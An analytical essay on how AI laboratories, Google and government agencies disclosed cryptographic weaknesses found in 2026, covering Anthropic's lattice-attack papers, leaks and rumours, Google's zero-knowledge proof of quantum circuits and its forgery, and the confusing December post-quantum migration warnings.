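Reporting how much effort went into each system also prevents a misleading comparison. If a laboratory spends nearly all its time on system A and finds a weakness, users may move to system B because it appears unbroken, when it may only be less tested. Anthropic's November results partly avoid this problem because the company reported on structured and unstructured lattices together. Its AI models found an attack on some structured lattice problems but none on unstructured ones, and CIRG called this "meaningful evidence" for the security of mainstream unstructured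 systems. A failure is more informative when the same models have succeeded on a related problem, because the success shows they can find such attacks.

Nobody outside a laboratory can easily check its report that a model searched for a month and found nothing, whereas a mathematician can check a proof. To let others check the report, laboratories would have to publish records of the search or let outsiders repeat it, and they may not want rivals to know how much computing power they used. A failed search also becomes less reassuring as better models appear, so laboratories would have to search again.

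If a laboratory regularly reported its failed attacks on ten systems and then left one out, readers might guess that it had found an attack on that system, and they would know where to look for it. The laboratory could reduce this risk by publishing at fixed intervals and announcing in advance that it will omit systems for several reasons, including lack of time. But it can't remove the risk while it is keeping some successful attacks secret.

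### What leaked, and what people made of it

News of a result got out during the two weeks, but the method stayed private. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had been answering questions on his blog about the rumours. When he wrote *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson 2026), a few hours before the papers came out, he knew roughly what the main result was but not how the algorithm worked.

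Most people had much less accurate information. *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said on social media that a few people had told him an AI laboratory could break RSA-2048. Others wrote about a fast way to factor large numbers, which would let an attacker forge almost any website's credentials. Reuters reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the RSA claim. The rumours also came at a bad time. Less than two weeks earlier, researchers had used AI to find a critical flaw in Java, a widely used programming language, and companies' hurried repairs had caused outages.

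The papers concerned systems that people were adopting to replace RSA, not ways to break RSA itself. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said on November 28 that it had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat. Anthropic did not answer Otto's request for comment.

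The review group unintentionally added to the speculation. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted about CIRG on social media that weekend. At the time, the group's website described its role and named its members but listed its first statement only as "forthcoming". Weis then had to explain that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not a hint. A panel that had existed for years would have attracted less attention, because nobody could have guessed from its website that it was reviewing something important.

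Aaronson's experience shows that an embargo can also affect experts who never agreed to it. He had heard enough to believe that there was a real result, and he said so when readers asked him. By his account, hundreds of people on social media accused him of spreading rumours, and one demanded that his university fire him. He could have refused to answer, but readers would probably have drawn conclusions from that too.

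Publishing the papers corrected the rumours about what this research had achieved, but did not end all speculation, because two days later the US government announced the separate unpublished findings about cryptography in current use.

### Who knew, and who chose the reviewers

CIRG said that Anthropic had shared its results with "several of us", and Aaronson wrote of "many cryptographers", but neither gave a total. At least one person who was not on CIRG's list, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, also had advance knowledge. He posted a hash of the main paper's title, which an outsider soon matched by guessing the title.

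The earlier illustration of leaks assumed that each person had a 0.1% chance per year of revealing a secret. If Anthropic had told 50 people, the chance of a leak within two weeks would have been only about 0.2%. That rate may still be fair for the method, which is long, technical and easy to avoid discussing, but it is far too low for the existence of a result, which somebody can reveal with a joke or an odd silence. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, blamed accidental leaks and thought that the circle of outside reviewers was too large, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), which summarises another outlet's report. Drake also noted that the reviewers had used Slack, a workplace chat service, instead of an encrypted one such as Signal. A smaller circle might have reduced the risk of a leak, but some risk would have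 remained because government officials and Anthropic's employees also knew about the work.

It isn't clear how Anthropic chose the recipients. On its website, CIRG lists its members and invites others to contribute, but does not explain how it selects people or incidents. Otto noted that the group also did not say there how it would publish its findings or whether it had any formal authority.

Few people understand both lattices and quantum algorithms well enough to review such a paper, and many of them have built their careers on lattices. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, a CIRG member, helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Vinod Vaikuntanathan lists an affiliation with Duality Technologies, the company that Goldwasser co-founded. They are consulted for this expertise, but they also have some interest in the reputation of lattice cryptography. The group's request for alternatives based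 on diverse designs is reassuring because it does not protect the position of lattices.

A more basic weakness is that Anthropic chose its own reviewers. A laboratory that wanted a favourable assessment could choose people likely to give one. Anthropic reduced this problem by publishing the papers on the same day as the assessment, so that cryptographers it had not consulted could disagree.

### Two weeks, a weekend or several months

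Aaronson did not see why Anthropic hadn't released the paper as soon as the rumours began, since the attack posed no imminent threat. Nobody needed time to write a patch, and no attacker could have used the method. Meanwhile, security teams spent a weekend worrying about RSA because of the delay.

There was also some risk that others would reach similar results. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and build on a mathematical result from OpenAI. Anthropic's attack is separate, so this is not a case of rediscovery, but the other attacks show that more than one laboratory's work was affecting the field.

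The best argument for waiting is that defenders also needed to know how much computation the attack would take. Without that estimate, the first accurate headline could have been that an AI had found a fast quantum attack on the mathematics behind the new standards, and a company might have stopped its migration in response. An accurate report of the theory alone could therefore have done more harm than the false rumour about RSA, which would at least have pushed the company towards post-quantum cryptography, though perhaps too hastily.

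Anthropic could have released a short notice over the weekend saying that its forthcoming papers concerned quantum attacks on lattices and had no practical effect on systems in use. That would have addressed many of the worst fears about the papers without waiting for the full assessment. But if a laboratory that can't discuss everything it knows denies one rumour, people may treat its silence about the next as confirmation.

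Two weeks was long enough for the reviewers to establish that nobody had to replace ML-KEM or ML-DSA immediately. Once they knew that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, a more precise estimate would not have changed the advice. The time was still short. It included the Thanksgiving holiday, and the group relied on AI models for some of the work.

The short review was not enough to find out how far others could improve the attack, and another month with the same reviewers probably wouldn't have been either. Finding that out takes many researchers with different ideas, and they can start only after publication. A longer private review would have made more sense if the first estimate had been close to the capacity of a real machine, because every improvement would then have mattered to attackers and defenders would have needed time to prepare a replacement. A short review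 can show the finder whether the estimate is that close before they publish, which can't be undone.

More time might also have allowed NIST to respond on the day the papers were published. It issued its statement three days later, 17 days after Anthropic had shared drafts with the US government, although it isn't clear whether NIST received them. NIST decides what federal agencies must use, so for many organisations its view matters more than that of a new panel with no formal authority.

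### How experts and the press read the result

The headlines ranged from alarm to relief. Gulf News' *Anthropic is slowing AI development*, based on two news agencies' reports, described a cryptography "breakthrough". Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*, compared the papers with the weekend's apocalyptic rumours and found the papers harmless, though remarkable for cryptographers. Both descriptions are defensible, because the result was a theoretical breakthrough that did not affect the security of messages sent that day.

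Companies and agencies that had to advise users focused on the practical implications. In *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), published the same evening as the papers, Cloudflare assured its customers that the attacks would need machines that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Britain's NCSC saw no real threat to ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Woollacott's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (2026) reports that the agency advised keeping to the existing timetable, including the 2031 target for migrating high-priority systems.

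Experts disagreed more about the long term. NCSC described the necessary resources as "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". This is true of the published attack but does not cover a better version, which CIRG expected soon. Anthropic had become less confident in structured lattices over the long term, but still called the two standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

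Aaronson made the strongest claim, writing that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all." He expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, despite their larger keys, and had long thought that NIST took an unnecessary risk by choosing structured ones. But he had not yet read the papers, and his judgment concerned the theoretical difficulty of the problems. In the same post, he called the attack impractical and said it posed no imminent danger to current encryption.

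An organisation halfway through its migration can accept much of Aaronson's criticism and still follow CIRG's advice. It should finish moving away from RSA, because the structured lattice standards are much harder to break than RSA with any known attack. A manufacturer choosing an algorithm for equipment that will last 20 years has more reason to worry, because it can't easily switch later. It may be worth paying for a hybrid or a less structured system now.

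On December 3 NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Johnson (2026) reported in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that the agency was also considering retiring older cryptography sooner. Some former government experts told Johnson that such moves had more to do with preparing for future uncertainty than with any significant break.

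## Proving a result while withholding the method

A laboratory can warn people about an attack without publishing the method, but they then have to take the laboratory's word that the attack works. When Wang and colleagues announced their SHA-1 attack in 2005 before releasing the paper, some readers doubted it despite the team's reputation. The method is usually the best evidence, but the laboratory wants to keep it from attackers.

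Some attacks produce evidence that is safe to publish. The MD5 team published a forged certificate, and CWI and Google published two files with the same fingerprint. Anyone could confirm that those attacks worked while the code stayed private. But this is possible only if somebody can run the attack. In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group, Google Quantum AI, had a design that would let a quantum computer use fewer resources to break elliptic curve cryptography, a common kind of public-key cryptography. No existing machine was large enough to run it, so the only direct evidence was the design. The group published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the design.

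### What goes in and what comes out

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as how the prover knows it. Goldwasser and two colleagues introduced the idea in 1985. The version Google used starts with an ordinary computer program that anyone can read. The prover runs it on a secret input, and software condenses a record of every step into a short proof. The prover publishes the program's output and the proof but keeps the input secret.

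*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, an article by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. Google's program did something more complicated with a quantum circuit, a list of operations, called gates, for a quantum computer to perform.

| | Adding two numbers | Google's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Secret input | 2 and 3 | The quantum circuit |
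| Public program | Adds the numbers | Tests the circuit and counts its qubits and gates |
| Public output | 5 | Upper limits on the circuit's size, and its hash |
| What a verifier learns | The prover had two numbers that add up to 5 | Google had a circuit within those limits that passed every test |

In the first case the verifier can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In the second, the verifier can't see how the circuit works.

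Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits, but they can simulate Google's because it used a restricted set of operations. The program ran the circuit on 9,024 test inputs, which it derived from the circuit so that Google couldn't choose easy ones. If the circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99^9024, which is less than 2^−130.

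The tests are much less likely to catch rarer errors. A circuit that failed on 0.1% of inputs would pass about once in 8,300 attempts, so a prover could keep making trivial changes until one version passed. The proof therefore supports only the claim that the circuit is right at least 99% of the time. That is enough here, because the attack can tolerate occasional errors.

### Google's estimates

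*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large a quantum computer would have to be to break 256-bit elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much web traffic. Researchers already knew that a large enough quantum computer could do this.

A physical qubit is one of the machine's hardware units, and it makes frequent errors. Engineers plan to combine hundreds of them into each logical qubit so that those errors can be corrected during a long calculation. A Toffoli gate is an operation on three qubits that flips one of them if the other two are both 1. Performing it reliably takes a lot of time and hardware, so the number of Toffoli gates largely determines how long the attack takes.

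The team had two designs. The qubit and gate figures are upper limits.

| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer qubits | 1,200 | 90 million | 23 minutes |
| Fewer gates | 1,450 | 70 million | 18 minutes |

The running times are based on each Toffoli gate taking 15 millionths of a second, so 70 million of them take 1,050 seconds. An attacker could do about half the work before seeing the victim's key, which would cut the wait to roughly 9 or 12 minutes. Bitcoin records new transactions about every 10 minutes, so the attacker might be able to forge a competing payment in time.

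Either design would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, if the machine made about one error per thousand operations and connected each qubit to four neighbours. Google has demonstrated hardware like this only on a much smaller scale. The company described the figure as a reduction of about 20-fold, but the earlier estimate of about 9 million was for a different type of hardware, so the two are not strictly comparable. Logical resources can be compared more reliably. Google's designs kept the numbers of both logical qubits and Toffoli gates low. One earlier design needed only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, while another needed 200 million gates but more than twice as many logical qubits as the first.

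Babbush and colleagues focused on cryptocurrencies because a thief needs only one forged signature to take the money, and usually nobody can reverse the payment. They thought there was still time to migrate before a machine that can forge signatures exists, though less than before. But about 2.3 million bitcoin sit in vulnerable addresses that have been inactive for at least five years, and if the owners have lost their keys, nobody can move the coins somewhere safer.

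AI appears to have played no part in the discovery. Gidney (2026) writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he found the improvement himself about a year earlier, and the paper does not credit any AI system with it. The case matters to AI laboratories as a precedent for disclosure.

### Why Google withheld the circuits

Google had published such work in full before, including Gidney's 2025 estimate for RSA-2048. Gidney wanted to publish this result in full too, but he met objections for the first time, and the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. The objectors worried that if a large quantum computer arrived within a few years, some companies, especially hardware makers, would not have migrated in time, and the details might help attackers more than defenders.

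Babbush and colleagues argued that it had become prudent to stop publishing the details of better quantum attacks. They still wanted to publish the computing resources these attacks require, because people who overestimate them may put off migrating. They compared their decision to coordinated disclosure, in which people who find flaws often allow more time for those that are hard to fix.

The authors had another reason to provide evidence. A cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that somebody can break it could do damage even if the claim is false. Some of the authors owned cryptocurrencies, but they declared that they held no short positions, which would have made them money if prices fell.

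In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) say that Google engaged with the US government before sharing the research. They do not describe what officials asked for or whether the talks changed anything. They urge other research teams to use the same approach, and invite people in quantum computing, security, cryptocurrency and policy to agree on shared norms.

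The comparison with coordinated disclosure is incomplete because an embargo normally ends, and Google's announcement gave no date for releasing the circuits. If the company meant to wait until everyone had migrated, that could take a decade or more. Trail of Bits pointed out that a zero-knowledge proof can show people that they need to act, but does not replace the benefits of eventually publishing the details.

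### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits produced a proof that seemed to show a circuit better than both of Google's designs. The claimed circuit had 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and the proof passed Google's verification software.

Ryan's proof relied on mistakes in the public checking program, not on a better quantum attack. The mistakes let the program undercount the gates and accept a circuit that no quantum computer could run. A count of zero was obviously suspicious, but Ryan could have made the program report a believable number instead, and nobody could have told that proof from a genuine one by verifying it.

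Google fixed the flaws, and Babbush and colleagues posted a corrected version of the paper on April 15. The circuits had not changed, and the scientific claims stood.

The forgery shows that a verifier has to trust the public program. A valid proof establishes that the program accepted some secret input, so somebody still has to check that the program tests the right thing. Ryan could do that because Google had released the program with good documentation. A laboratory that also kept its checking program private would offer much weaker evidence. According to Trail of Bits, these proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof software rather than eliminating it. Few of the people who have to act on a warning can examine those either.

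### Hashes and a guessed title

Google also published a hash of each circuit. If it releases the circuits later, anyone can recalculate the hashes and confirm that they are the circuits it used for the proof. This technique, called a hash commitment, lets people prove afterwards that they had something at a particular time, but it does not show that what they had was correct.

A commitment can also fail to hide its contents, as Charles Hoskinson's hash of the lattice paper's title did. Michael DeBono, the outsider who guessed the title, had help from two AI models, Gemini and Fable, according to Aaronson. Anyone can check a guess by hashing it and comparing the two hashes, so DeBono did not have to reverse the original. Technical titles use a limited vocabulary, and a computer testing a million titles a second could test a billion in about 17 minutes.

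The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and to reveal both later. With 128 random bits, someone who guessed the title would still have to try up to 2^128 strings to confirm it. Google's circuits did not need this protection because each is a list of up to 17 million operations, and anyone who could guess the whole list would already have the design.

DeBono's guess did little harm because Anthropic published the paper the same day. If a laboratory intended to keep a weakness secret for years, attackers could learn from the title alone which system to study.

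### What the proof left unproven

*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, a paper by Symbolic Software, which advises clients on cryptography, sets out the limits of Google's evidence. The proof covers only the most computationally demanding step of the attack, which a quantum computer would repeat 28 times. Google used well-known techniques to calculate the resources needed for the whole attack from that step, but readers have to accept that calculation separately. The proof also doesn't cover the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits, which depends on hardware that nobody has built.

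Symbolic Software also objected that Google had not explained how errors in the single step would affect the complete attack. This probably matters little to defenders. If each of the 28 repetitions of the step failed 1% of the time, the attack would fail at most about 28% of the time, and an attacker could run the calculation again.

Symbolic Software's broader objection was that outsiders could verify only a claim that Google had chosen. They could not study the circuit for mistakes in the reasoning around it or look for ways to reduce the resources it needs. Defenders want to know how few resources the attack could eventually need, but the proof gives only an upper limit. Symbolic Software considered Google very credible but worried that less reliable organisations would claim the same right to withhold their evidence.

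The company nevertheless advised all its clients to design new systems around post-quantum cryptography. Moving too early wastes some money, but moving too late may expose data that can never be made secret again. So the warning changed at least one company's advice without revealing the method.

It is harder to tell how much the proof added to the credibility Google already had. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, an April discussion on NIST's public forum, Marcel Tiepelt wrote that the results were "not so surprising" and that Google had probably used optimisations like those in other recent work. Experts who already expected such an improvement might have believed Google without a proof. A proof would be more useful to an unknown researcher with a surprising result.

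Withholding the circuits also hindered defenders less here than it would in some other cases. The security of post-quantum systems does not rest on the mathematical problem that this attack solves, so their designers have little need to study the circuits. If the weakness were in a post-quantum system, the cryptographers assessing its replacements would need the method, which a zero-knowledge proof would not reveal.

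### Sixty-three days

On June 1, 63 days after Google submitted its paper, a researcher at the French institute Inria published circuits that need nearly the same resources. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Following earlier practice in the field, he released the full design and code so that others could reproduce the result.

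Luo and colleagues soon reduced the number of logical qubits to 835 in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026), although their design needs far more gates than Google's. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, tried to improve the step that Google's proof had covered. The table compares designs for that step alone.

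| Design | Published in 2026 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | March | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | March | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | June | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | June | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Long and colleagues, adapted version | September | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The contest scored each circuit by multiplying its qubits by its gates. By July 26 the best score was more than 50% below Google's, but the contest set a somewhat easier task. The version in the table, which the organisers adapted for use in a full attack, is about a third below Google's better score. Even this comparison is rough because the teams counted and tested differently. Long and colleagues stress that they have not assembled a complete attack.

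The AI agents were particularly good at making and testing many small changes, while people supplied goals and connections to earlier research. There was no comparison group without AI, so nobody knows how much the agents sped up the work. The problem suited them because a program could score every attempt automatically. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to use a zero-knowledge proof to keep a method secret, because a program that can verify the secret result can usually also show whether an AI agent's own attempts are getting closer to it.

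Gidney had not expected the method to stay secret through the year. An earlier Google paper on a different quantum algorithm had already explained the key technique, and Schrottenloher had read it. Gidney also thought that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing a solution exists can make it easier to find.

The timing gives some support to this view. Gidney had the result for most of a year without anyone publishing a match, and then someone published one within about two months of the announcement. But the paper with the key technique had come out only a few months before the announcement, so others may already have been close. One rediscovery also can't establish a rate. If other people matched such results once a year on average, there would still be a 16% chance of a match within 63 days.

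In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson compared Google's caution with the decision by the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in 1940 not to publish their calculation of how much uranium a nuclear chain reaction would need. That estimate would have shown a rival that a bomb was feasible. Google did publish its estimate, which was risky because it gave other researchers a target and evidence that they could reach it. But defenders needed the number to plan their migration, so withholding it would have removed most of the benefit of the warning.

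Withholding the circuits would have protected people only if they had stayed secret until somebody built a machine that could run them, and perhaps for years after that, which was never likely. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, argued that Schrottenloher's paper gave security teams the open, reproducible evidence they had needed in March. Ivezic sells advice on migration, but the point is sound because the open designs confirmed Google's estimate and showed that the attack could need even fewer resources.

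Gidney now thinks that the benefits of such proofs are negligible and that we "should just publish openly." That conclusion fits an attack that needs a machine nobody has yet. It is less convincing for an attack that criminals could run immediately, because even two months of secrecy might let the largest companies protect their users. But Gidney's last objection, that a proof reveals whom to threaten, bribe or hack for the secret, is also more serious in that case.

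## Warning the public without technical details

Google withheld its quantum circuits in March 2026 but told the public which cryptography the attack would break, how large a machine the attack would need and how outsiders could check the claim. The US agencies that announced new AI discoveries on December 2 gave the public none of this information. They asked people to speed up a migration that many had already planned, and other organisations added details over the next three days.

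### The statements of December 2 to 5

The NSA addressed its own notice to the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, the government's most sensitive classified and military networks. Matishak and Martin reported that the agency urged them to "immediately accelerate" their migration. The NSA said AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented a "significant threat".

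On the same day, the NSA published a second text for the public with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president. They wrote that they had consulted the companies and that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. But they still wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly.

The two texts don't contradict each other, but seeing only one would have given a very different impression from seeing only the other. The phrase "immediate and widespread" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody faces an immediate threat, or that a few people do.

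Late that evening, eight companies backed the government in a two-sentence statement. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. They asked organisations to move to NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible", but set no date and did not mention the discoveries. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that Australian agencies joined the call.

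Many people assumed that the agencies were talking about Anthropic's lattice papers, which had come out two days earlier. On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that they were not. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the discovery was new and valid, concerned other algorithms currently in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. He also said "there is no immediate threat," a point the American wording had left ambiguous, and he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and he referred journalists to the NSA for questions about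 who had made it.

Late the same day, NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that the statement seems to refer to the published lattice papers, so it was unclear whether it also covered the private findings. NIST also didn't link to the statement from its home page or news pages.

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies involved. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The table shows what the public knew by the end of that day.

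| Question | What the agencies and companies disclosed | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Whether they found the same ones |
| When? | In recent months | Exact dates |
| How? | While testing unreleased models | The methods |
| What do they affect? | The mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | The names of the algorithms |
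| How serious are they? | No immediate threat to the public | Whether they weaken the algorithms or break them completely, and what an attack would need |
| Is the claim true? | NCSC called the discovery valid | Who checked it, and how |
| What should people do? | Move to post-quantum cryptography sooner | |
| When will the public learn more? | The companies gave no date | |

The first two rows matter because if both laboratories found the same weakness within a few months, other people may well find it soon. If they found different ones, it is harder to infer from their success how long either will stay secret. Without the dates, outsiders also can't work out how long the government knew before it warned the public.

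The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent anyone from using the models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could slow rediscovery by the companies' own customers and staff, but they have no effect on other laboratories' models.

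### How people read them

In *What do we do with keys?*, the programmer Matthew Garrett (2026) summed up the week's interpretations of the NSA's text as "All cryptography is broken", "Everything is fine" and "It depends". The press was divided too. In *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies urge*, Oreskovic (2026) reported that many observers wondered whether the danger had already arrived. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But Geller's article opened by saying the government had warned that AI models were getting closer to doing so, which is more alarming than the agencies' own assessment.

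Some of the people who raised the alarm had been briefed on details they couldn't share. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote on social media, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He added that he couldn't give all the details yet, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Readers learned that an informed person was worried, but not what they should do differently. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026), by the security consultant Adam Shostack, reports that Prince later softened the message and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Shostack found those guidelines "not very clear" and directed readers to other people's interpretations.

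Even the vocabulary was confusing. The US government now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write "AI", and a reader of Bruce Schneier's blog asked whether "SI companies" were companies that had adopted the metric system.

Schneier raised a more serious objection to the advice. In *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), he wrote that it surprised him because cryptographers have had less time to study the post-quantum algorithms, which might make them more vulnerable to AI, not less. The objection was reasonable, especially as Anthropic had published its model's attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards only three days earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI partly answered it on December 5, when they said that the new standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The new standards could still have other weaknesses,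 which is one reason CIRG, the panel that reviewed the lattice papers, encouraged hybrids.

Commentators also used the official guidance and unnamed sources to try to infer which systems were affected. Neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed any of their conclusions, and Matishak and Martin note that the NSA did not describe any algorithm in its guidance as broken or weakened. Johnson reports that by the end of the week, some people feared that banks and large parts of the internet would become vulnerable within days or weeks. Nothing in the official statements supported this. Johnson calls the disclosure process "messy and confusing" and blames the lack of details for the speculation.

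### Bitcoin and the migration plans

The price of bitcoin fell as people worried about its security, according to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank (*What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*). Segal also quotes a post in which Elon Musk said that "older protocols are no longer secure," which the agencies had not said.

It is harder to tell how much of the fall the warnings caused. Rumours about encryption had circulated since the previous weekend, the lattice papers came out on the Monday, and cryptocurrency prices often move for unrelated reasons. A careful study would compare the price change right around each statement with the changes in other risky assets over the same period.

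If the warnings did cause the fall, investors may have reacted reasonably rather than panicked. When nobody knows which systems are affected, anyone who owns something that depends on cryptography has to consider that it might be one of them. Withholding the names therefore casts doubt on sound systems too. Google's researchers had worried in March that an unsupported claim could damage a cryptocurrency even if it was false, and a true but vague claim can do similar damage.

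Several organisations changed their migration plans that week, but not all of them did so because of the public warnings.

| Organisation | Plan before December 2 | What it announced afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish migrating in several years | Finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems |
| Google | Finish its own migration by 2029 | Chrome will stop trusting some older certificates |
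| NIST | Disallow quantum-vulnerable cryptography after 2035 | A revised, faster timetable, to follow soon |
| NCSC | Priority systems first, on a published timetable | No change |

The two laboratories made the clearest change, but they had seen the findings, so their decision is little evidence of how an organisation would respond to a warning without details. The companies didn't estimate when an attack will be possible, and the first half of 2027 may simply reflect caution.

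Google had set its 2029 target before the warnings (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). In August its cloud division had promised to deal with the risk from stored traffic in 2027 and to meet wider goals by 2028 (Mascellino, 2026, *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone*). Heather Adkins of Google wrote in *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography* (2026) that the company had championed the change since 2015. Johnson reported Chrome's plan to drop some older certificates on December 4. The timing suggests a connection to the warnings, but Google had been preparing for a decade and might have made the same announcement anyway.

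NIST approved its transition plan on October 21 (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*) and promised a faster one only 43 days later. In its December statement, the agency referred to recent reports from Anthropic and the NSA, and to rapid advances in AI and quantum computing. A link to the week's events is therefore likely, but the statement does not show how much weight NIST gave to the private findings.

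The NCSC kept its deadlines but took a firmer tone. Whitehouse said that people who might have thought the deadlines were optional could no longer use the excuse that a large quantum computer "may never turn up". Removing that excuse may be the warning's most useful effect, because many managers had probably thought only about quantum computers, even though Mosca's inequality applies equally to attacks from new mathematics.

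*Tech giants accelerate post-quantum cryptography rollouts* (Irei, 2026) reports that by December 8 more large technology companies were setting aggressive deadlines. But hospitals, utilities and small manufacturers have to find money and staff first, so it will take months to see whether the warning affected them. Many users of MD5 waited for a demonstration even though the research was public, and these organisations have much less evidence to go on.

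### Did silence cause the panic?

Soghoian blames the people who issued the warnings. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, said very little, and academic cryptographers were mostly quiet. Soghoian understands that those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and could lose access to the biggest event of their careers by speaking. That left the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, as the most useful source of technical information. Without a trusted explanation, people panicked, and Soghoian fears that they will now rush their upgrades. By comparison, companies had years to plan and test their repairs for the year 2000 problem, when they had to correct software that stored years as two digits.

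Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, puts more of the responsibility on readers. In a post that Soghoian summarises, Joyce said people were reading too much into the notices, which described a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Segal largely agrees. The warnings asked organisations to list and replace old systems, a task they had known about for years. Segal thinks social media and AI hype made this dull instruction sound like a warning of imminent disaster. Schneier thought the panicked statements were unwarranted but called the matter "real and important".

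Neither Joyce nor Soghoian wants organisations to treat the warning as an emergency, but they disagree about whether the official texts made that clear.

Readers are probably not solely to blame, because one text told some of them to act immediately, another told everyone that there was no immediate and widespread threat, and neither explained how to reconcile the two messages.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not say explicitly why they were withholding their methods, but the rest of their statement suggests the reason. They test models for cryptographic ability partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and publishing the methods would take that time away. They also cited Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. If that argument is right, secrecy will protect people only temporarily, and the public needs to use that time well.

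This is a good argument for withholding the methods, but it doesn't explain the confusion of the first three days. By December 5 the public knew that the post-quantum standards were unaffected, that the lattice papers were a separate matter and that criminals probably couldn't use the discovery. An attacker could not have built anything from these facts. The agencies could have included them on December 2, which would have made the most worrying interpretations much harder to sustain.

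The agencies may have had reasons for the delay. Three US offices, a foreign partner and several competing companies had to agree on what to say, and each assurance that a system is safe slightly narrows the search for the vulnerable one. But if they needed three more days to agree on the wording, they could probably have held the warning until then, since they said the threat was not immediate. Waiting would have risked the news leaking first, as it had with the lattice papers.

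### What a useful warning contains

A warning should tell people which systems are affected, how urgent the problem is, what to do and when they will learn more. Naming the affected systems is the hardest of these to do safely.

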